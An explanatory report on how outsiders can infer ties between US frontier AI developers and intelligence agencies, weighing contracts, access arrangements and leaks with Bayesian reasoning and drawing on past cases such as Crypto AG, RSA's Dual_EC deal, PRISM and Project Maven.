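# Public signs of ties between frontier AI developers and intelligence agencies

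## What the ties consist of and how to read a public sign of them

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the United States the main ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and all four signed agreements with the Department of Defense in July 2025. Some of them also deal with the country's intelligence agencies, which want their models and their engineers' help. Since June 2026 the agencies have also had a say in judging how dangerous the developers' newest systems are. Both sides keep most of this secret, so outsiders have to infer it from legally required disclosures and leaks, including contract records, appointments, job advertisements, court filings and press reports.

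It is easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a public sign of a tie. In March 2026 OpenAI, in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), reported the department's assurance that "intelligence agencies like the NSA" would not use the company's services. (The NSA, or National Security Agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects US government networks. "Department of War" is a second name that the Department of Defense has used since September 2025.) At the time OpenAI had a $3.5 million agreement to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare arm, according to the contract record on HigherGov (2025), a procurement-data site. Joshua Rudd runs both the NSA and Cyber Command, and the Senate confirmed him to the two posts on 10 March 2026, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

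The statement can be true despite the contract, because Cyber Command is a separate organisation from the NSA and US law does not count it as an intelligence agency. The contract does show that OpenAI was working for the organisation closest to the NSA, which makes a tie to the NSA itself somewhat more likely. How much more likely depends on how often companies get such contracts without having a tie to the NSA.

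### The agencies and their parent departments

US law names 18 organisations as the intelligence community, the group of agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. Nine of them are part of the Department of Defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Four are large agencies: the NSA; the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which studies foreign militaries; the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency; and the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites. The other five are the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force.

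Two organisations outside the department are independent. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects foreign intelligence and has historically led covert action, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates the whole group. The remaining seven belong to other departments. The FBI's intelligence branch, for example, is part of the Justice Department.

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, but most of the department does no intelligence work, so a defence contract is weak evidence of an intelligence tie. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a version of ChatGPT for a platform that 3 million civilian and military staff use. According to a description quoted in The Washington Times, the company's earlier defence agreement was to help with health care for service members, acquisition data and cyber defence. Most of that work does not require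 the involvement of an intelligence agency.

US law also distinguishes military operations from intelligence work, though the two overlap. As Fortune (2026) explained, Title 10 of the US Code generally governs military operations, including Cyber Command's support for them, while Title 50 generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action, which is where most of the NSA's and CIA's work falls. The DIA works under both. The Congressional Research Service uses "defense intelligence" for a wider group than the nine agencies, including the intelligence staffs of the combatant commands, of which Cyber Command is one. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) showed that the four agreements of July 2025 also listed "intelligence analysis" among the problems the models were to address. A defence contract is therefore weak evidence of a tie to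 an intelligence agency.

### Five kinds of tie

The clearest tie is a sale. The agency gets a technology it could not make itself. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, an article with Horowitz, that the United States "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from" what it is buying. The developer gets money, but the amount can be small relative to its revenue. The July 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million each. Anthropic's projected yearly revenue had reached $19 billion by March 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Jack Poulson cites in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Even at its ceiling, such an agreement would bring in about 1% of a year's revenue. On money alone, the agency looks like the more dependent party.

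People also link the companies and the agencies. Some former officials join companies, as when former NSA director Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board, and some company engineers work alongside officials. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's defence agreement, which The Intercept obtained, provides for engineers the company can send to combatant commands. Anthropic's engineers have reportedly been showing NSA officials how to use its models (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). The agency comes to rely on the engineers' know-how, while the company comes to rely on security clearances, the permissions to see classified information that only the government can grant or revoke.

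An agency may also test a developer's models. Under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), printed in the Federal Register, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning those that pass a classified threshold of hacking ability. Developers may choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The agency therefore needs the developer's goodwill to get early access, while the developer needs a favourable or at least a prompt verdict from a secret test. The order has officials share the results only "as appropriate". Defense One's *'It would be insane' for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) quotes Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying it would be "insane" for the agencies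 to lack early access to models with uses in hacking and cyberdefence.

Foreign spies and copyists target frontier developers, so the agencies have information to offer them in return. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), together with the FBI and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, warned that companies based in China were "distilling" American models on an industrial scale, meaning they were training their own systems on the American models' answers. A developer can see odd traffic on its own service but not who in another country ordered it, which an intelligence agency can sometimes find out. A company that relies on such warnings has a reason to stay on good terms with the agencies that supply them. Information also flows the other way. The July 2025 agreements allowed the department to brief the companies on threats, and Google was to inform the department about adversaries' AI tactics.

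The remaining tie is the government's power over the company, which is mostly held above the intelligence agencies. In March 2026 the defence secretary designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier from certain federal contracts, after the company refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. In June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to keep two of its models from all foreign nationals, and the company switched both off for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). A presidential memorandum from the same month requires national security agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, according to Nguyen and Horowitz. The NSA's own power is narrower. Its director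 can attach the "covered" label, and developers cannot opt out of the assessment behind it (Breaking Defense, 2026).

In all these cases, the company depends on the government's permission. But officials can also hurt their own side by withholding it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) describes how parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, one of the two models, because of the June restrictions.

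An agency and a company can have several of these ties at once. In April 2026 the NSA was using an earlier Mythos model, according to two sources cited in Axios's *Scoop* (2026). At the time, the NSA's parent department was calling the model's maker a danger to national security. Together with the engineers and the testing role, this use makes the relationship an entanglement, in which each party has come to depend on the other for some mixture of money, staff, access, information and permission.

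### What "access" to a model can mean

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in August 2026, "We want access to all the models." He named no companies and did not say whether any had handed over an unreleased system. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), which reported the remark, noted that "access" could cover several arrangements. These arrangements differ a good deal in who controls what.

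The agency may use a service that the company runs. Officials send requests to a model on computers that the company controls, and the company can update its safeguards or cut off the service. OpenAI describes its classified defence deal this way, saying that the deployment is cloud-only and that OpenAI operates the safety filters.

Alternatively, the agency may hold a copy of the model inside a government network. The developer may see little of what officials do with it and may have no easy way to withdraw it. The two arrangements can overlap. OpenAI says it keeps control of its service even though the service runs in a classified environment. In either case, the June memorandum shifts control towards the government. Nguyen describes its central demand as "no kill switches", meaning that no company should be able to disable or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge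 and approval.

An agency may also have the model on loan for testing, either to test the model itself or to use it to test something else. A US official told The Economist's defence editor that NSA red teams, which attack their own side's networks to find weaknesses, had Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for selected defenders. The official said the teams later lost access. Another person told Defense One that the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under prior arrangements. If so, the NSA had access to one family of models on two different sets of terms.

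A report that an agency "has access" could therefore describe either a short trial or daily use against foreign networks. For example, the Axios article *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (April 2026) used the same wording for the NSA, a spy agency, and the Commerce Department's testing institute, a civilian laboratory, when it listed both as having access to Mythos.

### How to weigh a sign

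Intelligence analysts have the same problem with foreign governments. Jack Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, an article that the CIA released in 1994, observed that evidence seldom settles a case; as it accumulates it usually just moves one explanation or another along a scale of probability. Zlotnick's *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis* took up the standard rule for working out how far it should move:

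odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

A sign's likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing it if the tie exists, divided by the probability of seeing it if the tie does not exist. A sign that is equally likely in both cases has a ratio of 1 and is not evidence either way, even if it looks suggestive. The tie has to be specific, because a sign that an agency tests a company's models may not be a sign that it buys them.

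Someone still has to judge the probabilities that go into the rule. *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, an account of the CIA's trials, reports "many limitations" and results that were least satisfying on the Middle East, the most complex of three problems. The rule is useful here mainly because it makes the analyst ask how often the sign would appear even if there were no tie.

Forgery is one way a sign can appear where no tie exists. Poulson reports that the security researcher Ronald Lovelace planted two fake $1 subawards to OpenAI in official US procurement databases to show that it could be done. The possibility of forgery limits how high the likelihood ratio can be. If a false record would turn up in one out of 50 cases where no tie exists, the ratio for a genuine-looking record can't exceed 50. The harder and more expensive a sign is to fake, the higher this limit.

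Signs also tend to appear late. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get the July 2025 agreements, and it published its account in September 2026, with many passages of the agreements still blacked out. The Cyber Command agreement began in October 2025, and Poulson's article on it dates from late March 2026 at the earliest. Because a new sign often reflects ties from the year before, finding none from the past six months is little evidence that there were no ties in that period.

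A reader can still weigh the absence of a public sign by estimating how likely that absence would be if the tie existed. In April 2026 Anthropic gave around 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview and announced 12 of them. The NSA was not among the 12, though according to Axios's sources it had the model all along. If the NSA was as likely as any other recipient to be announced, it would be missing from the list 70% of the time (28 in 40) if it had access, and always if it did not. The likelihood ratio of the absence is then 0.7, which would lower the probability of NSA access from 50% to 41% for a reader who knew only the list. A spy agency is surely less likely than a software company to want its name announced, so the true drop should be even smaller.

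### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that the question is whether an imaginary developer sells to an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense. Every number here is made up. Before looking at any evidence, a reader puts the odds at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. The reader then considers these possible signs:

| Sign | Probability if the tie exists | Probability if it does not | Likelihood ratio |
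|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisement that requires a clearance | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| Published defence contract for classified work, end user not named | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Published contract that names the agency | 30% | 0.3% | 100 |

The reader first sees the job advertisement, which doubles the odds to 1:2, a probability of 33%. The reader then learns of the contract with no named end user. This triples the odds to 3:2, or 60%, and the reader concludes that the company probably does work for the agency.

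The mistake is in the second multiplication. A company that wins classified defence work needs cleared staff to carry it out, whoever the end user is. OpenAI's own defence deal provides for cleared engineers, so it could account for such advertisements without any intelligence customer. Suppose, then, that a developer with a classified contract advertises for cleared staff 90% of the time and a developer without one does so 15% of the time, whether or not it has the intelligence tie. These figures agree with the table:

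- with the tie: 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60
- without the tie: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30

Once the reader knows about the contract, however, the advertisement is 90% likely whether or not the tie exists, so its likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 2. The correct odds are 1 to 4 multiplied by 3 alone, which gives 3 to 4, or a probability of 43%. Counting one cause twice had made the tie seem more likely than not.

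A contract that names the agency is much stronger evidence. On the invented figures, it alone would raise the original odds from 1:4 to 25:1, a probability of 96%. With weaker signs, the reader has to judge how probable each new one was given everything already counted. A second clearance advertisement from the same company would add almost nothing to the 43%, but an agency official's independent account of using the model could add a great deal.

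## Earlier company ties to intelligence agencies that later came to light

That example used invented numbers because nobody has measured how often such signs appear when a company has a tie to an intelligence agency and when it doesn't. The nearest substitute is past cases in which the truth came out. The four cases below show what an outsider could have known at the time and how close to the truth that evidence would have led them.

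### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought it for about $5.75 million. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, tells the story using a 96-page internal CIA history and a parallel German account.

In 1951, before the purchase, the company's founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his best machines only to countries the United States approved. In return, the US government would make up his lost sales. By 1967 the NSA had designed all the inner workings of a new electronic model. The company made secure versions for friendly governments and weakened ones for the rest. At times the machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded.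 The BND sold its share to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA continued the operation until 2018.

A Liechtenstein law firm hid the owners behind shell companies and bearer shares, whose holders don't have to be registered. The ownership stayed secret for 50 years, but for about half of that time there were press reports that the machines were suspect. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992, and after his release he took his suspicions to Swiss journalists. An engineer the company had fired appeared anonymously on Swiss television in 1994. The next year The Baltimore Sun reported that NSA officials had visited the company in the mid-1970s, posing as consultants. They gave their real names, which an employee wrote down. Der Spiegel (1996) quoted a former employee as saying that the BND's cipher office prescribed how the machines generated their codes.

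The company's chief executive, Michael Grupe, went on Swiss television and disputed charges that he knew to be true, which "may have saved the program", according to the CIA history. When the Sun's article came out, the company called the allegations "pure invention" and "old hearsay". Wayner (1995) passed on these quotations to a cryptography mailing list in *Balto Sun Followup*.

An official inquiry also seemed to count in the company's favour. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, the federal police questioned Bühler and 20 other people in 1994. Only two of them could describe any tampering, and the police could not establish who owned the company. In 1997, at the company's request, the police sent it a letter summarising their inconclusive findings. Switzerland's own foreign intelligence service had known since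 autumn 1993 that foreign intelligence services were behind the company, and was using that knowledge to break the weakened ciphers itself. It told the police that it had no sign of such involvement.

By 1996 a careful reader should probably have believed that the machines were rigged. The names in the meeting notes were hard to explain innocently. The engineers' testimony was weaker than it looked, because the television report and the Sun both withheld names, so readers could not tell how many separate witnesses there were. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier treated the matter as settled long before the leak, and wrote in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (2020) that the disclosure "isn't really news" apart from the documents. At least half a dozen countries cancelled or suspended their contracts in the 1990s, but Iran, which had arrested Bühler, resumed buying almost at once.

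### RSA Security and Dual_EC_DRBG

RSA Security sold BSAFE, a toolkit that other companies used to build encryption into their products. Encryption software makes its secret keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. For years, BSAFE's default source of these numbers was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had created with a hidden weakness. In December 2013, the Reuters article *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (Menn, 2013) reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA. According to Tom's Guide's *NSA Paid RSA $10 Million to Use Flawed Security Standard*, two sources told Reuters that making the generator the default was a key part of the deal. The unit that made BSAFE took in only $27.5 million a year.

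The tie came to light in two stages. In September 2013, The New York Times reported on the weakness, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The contract became public three months later.

RSA "categorically" denied the report. It said it had never entered into any contract "with the intention of weakening" its products, according to CRN's *RSA Denies Report That NSA Paid It $10 Million*. It also denied a secret contract to adopt a "known flawed" generator. Both statements about contracts would still be true if RSA had taken the money without knowing about the flaw. Dozens of current and former employees gave Reuters a similar account, according to Channel Futures. They said the company had been wrong to agree but that NSA officials had misrepresented the agency's aims.

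Sources also disagree about the dates. *NSA Spying* (Schneier, 2013) quotes RSA as saying that it chose the default in 2004, when the NSA had "a trusted role" in efforts to strengthen encryption. Tom's Guide dates both the choice and the contract to 2006. If RSA's date is right, the money did not buy the original decision, though it may have helped to keep the generator as the default. Either way, RSA's later conduct counts against the company. It kept the generator as the default until the US standards institute, NIST, withdrew its support in September 2013, according to Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. Cryptographers had by then doubted the generator for six years, according to the privacy site BestVPN.

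Besides those doubts, the other public sign was RSA's announcement in March 2006 that the NSA had chosen BSAFE for "a classified communications project". Computerworld found the announcement after the Reuters report. From these two signs, anyone could know that the NSA was an RSA customer and, later, that the generator was suspect. Neither fact showed that the NSA had paid RSA to favour the generator. The announced sale could also have innocently explained any other contact between the two.

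### PRISM

PRISM was an NSA programme for collecting foreign targets' emails, chats and files from American internet companies. The Guardian and The Washington Post disclosed it on 6 June 2013, again from Snowden's documents. One leaked slide described collection "directly from the servers" of nine services: Microsoft, Yahoo, Google, Facebook, PalTalk, AOL, Skype, YouTube and Apple. According to the slides, Microsoft had taken part since 2007 and Apple since 2012.

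The companies issued denials within a day. Apple said that it had "never heard of PRISM" and that it gave no agency "direct access" to its servers (quoted in Elmer-DeWitt, 2013). In *What the ...?*, Google's chief executive and chief legal officer denied both "direct access" and a "back door", and said that Google handed over user data "only in accordance with the law" (Page and Drummond, 2013).

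These statements could be true even though the programme existed. PRISM was the NSA's name for it, and a company could comply for years without hearing the name. The programme rested on section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government compel a company to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. A company that answers such a demand by sending the data has not given anyone direct access to its servers. Truthdig's *Tech Companies Deny Secret Collaboration With NSA* reproduced a passage in which the Washington Post itself allowed that the slide's author might have been imprecise. GeekWire reported that experts quoted by ABC News suspected the companies had chosen their words carefully. The denials were probably accurate about the technical arrangement, but they gave ordinary readers the false impression that the companies had no part in the programme.

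The best sign of the Section 702 program before it came to light was the statute itself. According to ASIS International's *Oversight Board Finds Section 702 Program Constitutional* (2014), the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that Congress had debated the statute in public and that its text "outlines the basic structure of the program". A reader of the statute could have been nearly certain that some large American providers were handing over data, but could not have learned which ones or how much.

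### Google and Project Maven

Google, now a frontier developer, worked on Project Maven, a Department of Defense project to identify objects in drone footage automatically. Interpreting surveillance video is intelligence work, although no intelligence agency held the contract. Google won its part of the project in September 2017, according to The Intercept (2018). The public learned of Google's role on 6 March 2018, when Gizmodo reported it after a leak from an internal Google mailing list.

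Google arranged to keep its role in Project Maven hidden, and its contract ran through ECS Federal, a staffing company in Virginia. In a leaked email that The Intercept published, a Google employee noted that the terms ruled out press releases without mutual consent and that the Pentagon would say nothing about Google without the company's approval. The employee warned that the work "will eventually get out" and suggested announcing it first. The researcher Jack Poulson told Marketplace (2020) that the federal procurement records for the project do not mention Google. The government later removed some of those records. Poulson found, in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*, that the entry for a $142 million Maven contract with ECS had disappeared, and a defence official cited a national security exception in the procurement rules.

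The department had publicised Maven in July 2017, as Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter* noted, so outsiders knew that somebody was supplying the technology. Vanian's *Defense Department Is Using Google's AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance* (2018) reported that Google confirmed its role on the day of the Gizmodo report. The Intercept (2019) reported that executives then played the contract down as worth $9 million, although internally they had hoped for as much as $250 million a year. After staff protests, Google said in June 2018 that it would let the contract lapse. A year after the disclosure, The Intercept was still using FOIA to try to learn which objects the software looked for and how often it was wrong.

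### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Years hidden | Earlier public signs | Route of disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | 50 from the purchase, 69 from the first agreement | Former employees' accounts and notes of an NSA visit, 1994–96 | Leaked CIA and BND histories, 2020 |
| RSA | 7 to 9 | Announced sale to the NSA, 2006; doubts about the generator from 2007 | Snowden's documents, then Reuters's sources, 2013 |
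| PRISM | Up to 6, depending on the company | The text of section 702 | Snowden's documents, 2013 |
| Google and Maven | About half a year | Official publicity for the project, without Google's name | Leak from a Google mailing list, 2018 |

All four ties left public signs. Most of these showed that an agency had a programme or that a product was suspect, but not the company's later-revealed tie to the agency. Only for Crypto AG could a reader have connected the company, the agencies and the tampering from press reports. In every case, someone with inside knowledge had to confirm the tie.

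### The selection problem

These cases are in the table because somebody disclosed them, and ties that stay secret may be quite different. The Crypto AG documents mention some that the table lacks. Miller reports that the CIA used money from that operation to secretly buy a second encryption company and prop up a third, but the documents contain no details of either. Chance also affects which ties come to light. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), the Swiss committee learned from a former defence minister's handwritten notes that another Swiss manufacturer had sold insecure devices to the federal government. The notebooks turned up in a library only after the committee had asked the defence ministry and the federal archives to look into the matter, according to GPDel's report.

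This distorts the table in two ways. Recent ties can appear in it only if they came out quickly, so secrets seem to last for less and less time, from 50 years down to half a year. A tie that began in 2005 and stays hidden for 50 years could not appear before 2055. The table also makes public signs look more reliable than they are, because reporters follow such signs, and ties that leave them are more likely to come out.

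Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 companies have secret ties and that ten of these ties leave public signs. Reporters expose four of the ten ties that leave signs and one of the ten that don't. Signs then preceded 80% of the known cases but 50% of all cases. If the same signs also appear at 25% of companies that have no tie, a reader who relies on the known cases will calculate a likelihood ratio of 3.2 (80 divided by 25) instead of the correct 2 (50 divided by 25).

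That 25% is the hardest number to find in practice. Newspapers rarely report that a suspicion proved unfounded, and nobody keeps a list of suspected companies that turned out to be innocent. Even such a list would contain mistakes. One compiled in 1997 might well have included Crypto AG as innocent because of the police letter. Four cases chosen this way cannot provide a likelihood ratio for any sign, but they show how particular signs and denials can mislead.

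### What carries over to AI developers

The exact wording of the companies' denials is the most useful part of this history. A denial alone is weak evidence either way, because an innocent company would also deny a tie. RSA's statement did not rule out a payment, and Google's did not rule out handing over data on legal demand. OpenAI's assurance that agencies like the NSA would not use its services did not rule out its contract with Cyber Command. When reading any such statement, it helps to list the arrangements it does not rule out.

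RSA's 2006 announcement shows that a disclosed tie may not be the whole relationship. This is especially relevant to AI developers because they often announce their government work. Ties that run through intermediaries can also be missed. For example, a search for Google's name would not have turned up Maven.

Other lessons apply less well to frontier AI developers. Crypto AG was useful only while its customers did not know who owned it. A company that sells an agency a model for analysing documents has much less need to hide the sale, and may want the publicity. The terms of the deal or the agency's use of the model are more likely to be secret. Money also gives the government less influence than it once did. The $10 million contract was worth more than a third of a year's revenue to the RSA unit, whereas Anthropic's 2025 defence agreement could bring in only about 1% of Anthropic's annual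 revenue. Permissions and access probably give the government more influence over a frontier developer than payment does.

Outsiders still learn of some ties through leaks rather than open announcements. In 2026 Google signed another defence contract over its employees' objections, and a researcher told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if the company had made the deal "in the dark". The researcher added that job cuts from automation had made it harder to organise the kind of protest that ended Google's part in Maven. If employees who fear for their jobs are also less willing to leak, outsiders will lose the route by which they first learned of Maven.

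## Contracts and procurement records

The United States publishes much of its spending, so outsiders can learn about some government work from public records. For an ordinary unclassified contract, anyone can look up the supplier, the buying office, the amount and a short description. Frontier developers' defence work is harder to see, mainly because the Department of Defense buys much of it through an unusual kind of agreement and keeps parts of the work secret.

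### How US spending becomes public

The department posts a notice of its larger awards each working day. In the two notices that announced the frontier developers' agreements, the smallest award was $8 million, so someone who follows only the notices will miss smaller deals, which appear, if anywhere, in government databases. The main one for military AI used to be the Federal Procurement Data System, which anyone could search anonymously. Poulson reports that in late February 2026 the system's website began redirecting visitors to another government site, SAM.gov. SAM.gov requires a login to see the records and limits automated downloads. Commercial sites such as HigherGov republish the same data.

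The department signed prototype agreements with the four developers, which US law calls "other transactions". Most ordinary procurement rules do not apply to these agreements, and the military uses them to buy experimental technology quickly. According to Poulson, they are also exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov, a public site for federal spending. The database entries that do exist give little detail. HigherGov's entry for Anthropic, *HQ08832590014*, describes the purchase only as "FRONTIER AI ANTHROPIC PROTOTYPE" and gives no industry code or number of bidders.

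A developer can also work with an agency through another company, and the main record then names only the company that the government pays directly. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* mentions that OpenAI joined a team led by the contractor Applied Intuition for a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. OpenAI's models were to turn spoken commands into digital instructions, according to a document Bloomberg had seen. Cloud companies are also common intermediaries. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) noted that Microsoft's cloud service with OpenAI's models had won approval for work at the highest classification level months before OpenAI signed its own defence agreement. An agency using the models this way would have paid Microsoft, so a search for OpenAI's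 name could have missed the payment, much as a search for Google's would have missed Project Maven.

Most purchases by the intelligence agencies are not public. The government publishes yearly totals for intelligence spending but not individual agencies' budgets or suppliers. Officials may also keep a contract out of the databases on national security grounds, an exception that a defence official cited when a Maven record disappeared. Finding no contract between a developer and the CIA is therefore almost no evidence that none exists, because such a contract would usually be hidden.

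The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request the contract itself and sue if the agency refuses or fails to answer. Officials may withhold classified information and, separately, trade secrets and confidential business information, so a passage can be redacted to protect the company even if nothing in it is classified. Sometimes the redactions leave nothing useful. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that when the outlet asked the Air Force Research Laboratory what it had received for more than $100,000 paid to a generative AI company, the laboratory sent back page after page of solid black.

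Delay can also make a records request pointless. In August 2026 the advocacy group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records on the government's new reviews of frontier models. It asked for fast handling because the value of the records "is measured in weeks". According to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the agencies produced nothing. By September the group was suing them.

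### The four agreements of 2025

The Department of War announced its agreement with OpenAI in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) and those with the other three developers in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), though press accounts usually date all four to July. The notices use nearly identical wording for each company, which was to "develop prototype frontier AI capabilities" for "warfighting and enterprise domains", meaning both combat and office work. The buyer was the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Neither notice connects an intelligence agency with the work.

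xAI's name is missing as well. The July notice lists Anthropic, Google and a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. On the same day xAI announced that it had won an award, and the department's AI office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). By elimination, AIQ Phase is almost certainly the name under which xAI signed. The database entry, HigherGov's *HQ08832590015*, does not mention xAI either. Anyone who searched these records for "xAI" would have wrongly concluded that it had no agreement.

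| Developer | Name in the records | Date of notice | Announced value | Money committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Public Sector LLC | 16 June 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,999 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| Google | Google Public Sector LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |
| xAI | AIQ Phase LLC | 14 July 2025 | $200,000,000 | $1,999,998 |

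The companies' announcements added little about the work. Anthropic described a two-year agreement "with a $200 million ceiling", and Kelly (2025) also used the word "ceiling" in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*. The one hint of something broader than a sale came from the department's AI office, which said the work would give the companies better insight into how their technology could benefit the department, DefenseScoop reported.

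Two months after the July awards, Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to ask the department what xAI's work covered in full and how its contract differed from the other three. She could not have learned either from the public records. Her office's *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* describes the letter, which cited reports that xAI was a late addition to the programme.

### What the contracts contain

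The Intercept sued for the contracts with help from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It obtained more than 400 pages, made up of the four original agreements and later amendments.

Besides the sale, all four agreements have an "information sharing" provision, under which the department could give the companies test datasets based on military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, and its plans for adopting AI. The briefings were meant to "inform development / release of technologies", so government threat information, some of it secret, could influence what a company builds and when it releases it. Customers and outside researchers would not see the briefings behind these decisions.

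In return, the companies were to comment on the department's AI strategy and brief officials on how well their models performed, how people might use them and where the technology was heading. Some briefings would take place in classified settings. Google would also lead several seminars on "responsible AI". Engineers and policy specialists from all four companies would join officials in tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how they would respond to an invented scenario.

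The contracts also include "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict the dangers their future models might pose. According to the contracts, developers have a clear view of upcoming technology and can help the department "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that relying on companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest. Khlaaf said their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tended to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race.

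The department still has good reason to ask a developer for a forecast about an unfinished model, since the developer knows the most about it, but the forecast is hard to check. Khlaaf raised this problem in 2025 in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, noting that the department had recently halved its operational testing office and that testing and risk assessment typically take much longer than the pace of the four contracts allowed. With fewer testers of its own, the department has to take more of a company's forecast on trust.

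Some of the most important passages are still redacted. The department added items to its purchase list as the project grew, and the government blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. An amendment to OpenAI's agreement dated 27 February 2026, from the time of its deal for classified networks, has a fully redacted section on "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but the government had not yet handed over their contracts for classified networks, so the absence doesn't show that the two companies accepted less oversight.

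Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that this appeared to be the first time anyone had explicitly described the extent of the collaboration. But The Intercept's account does not name any intelligence agency as a user of the prototypes. The documents are strong evidence that the companies and the department worked closely together, with military intelligence among the intended uses, but weak evidence about which agencies took part.

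### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One of the released documents led to a dispute over whether OpenAI had promised the military a model that seldom refuses users' requests. Refusals are one way a developer enforces limits on use. This account of events comes mainly from *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, an Intercept article (Biddle, 2026).

The document, a version of OpenAI's contract numbered P00003, calls for a custom AI tool with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 on a separate form that the company and the government signed on 6 February 2026. The Intercept had asked the department for only final, executed contracts and to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft.

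The Intercept asked the government whether the clause was in the final agreement. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Department of Defense in the lawsuit answered that the document was the signed and executed version. The Intercept also contacted OpenAI. Hours after confirming the document, the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant to one of the department's under secretaries, then told The Intercept there might be "wires crossing" between the released files and the executed contract.

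OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the document appeared to be an early draft from the department. He said OpenAI rejected the wording, the department agreed to remove it, and the company "has never agreed" to such language. Department spokesman Jacob Bliss said the phrase does not appear in any current contract between the department and OpenAI, according to *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

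The department very likely asked for the clause, because OpenAI says it turned the request down. A general-purpose model may decline routine military questions simply because they mention weapons, and any military buyer would want fewer such refusals, so the request does not show that the department had forbidden uses in mind. But a model that rarely refuses is also a weaker check on improper uses, so the limits would depend more on the contract and on whoever monitors it.

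It is less clear whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording, but it probably did not sign the clause in those words. The signed form is the best evidence that it did, but it only commits the company to something numbered P00003, and the department may have used that number for both a draft and a final text. The lawyer's confirmation adds little, because the lawyer may have relied on the same file. OpenAI's denial is specific, and lying about a document that a court could still order the government to release would be risky. The department's statement is weaker evidence that OpenAI did not sign, because a clause that was once in force and later removed would also be absent from its *current* contracts.

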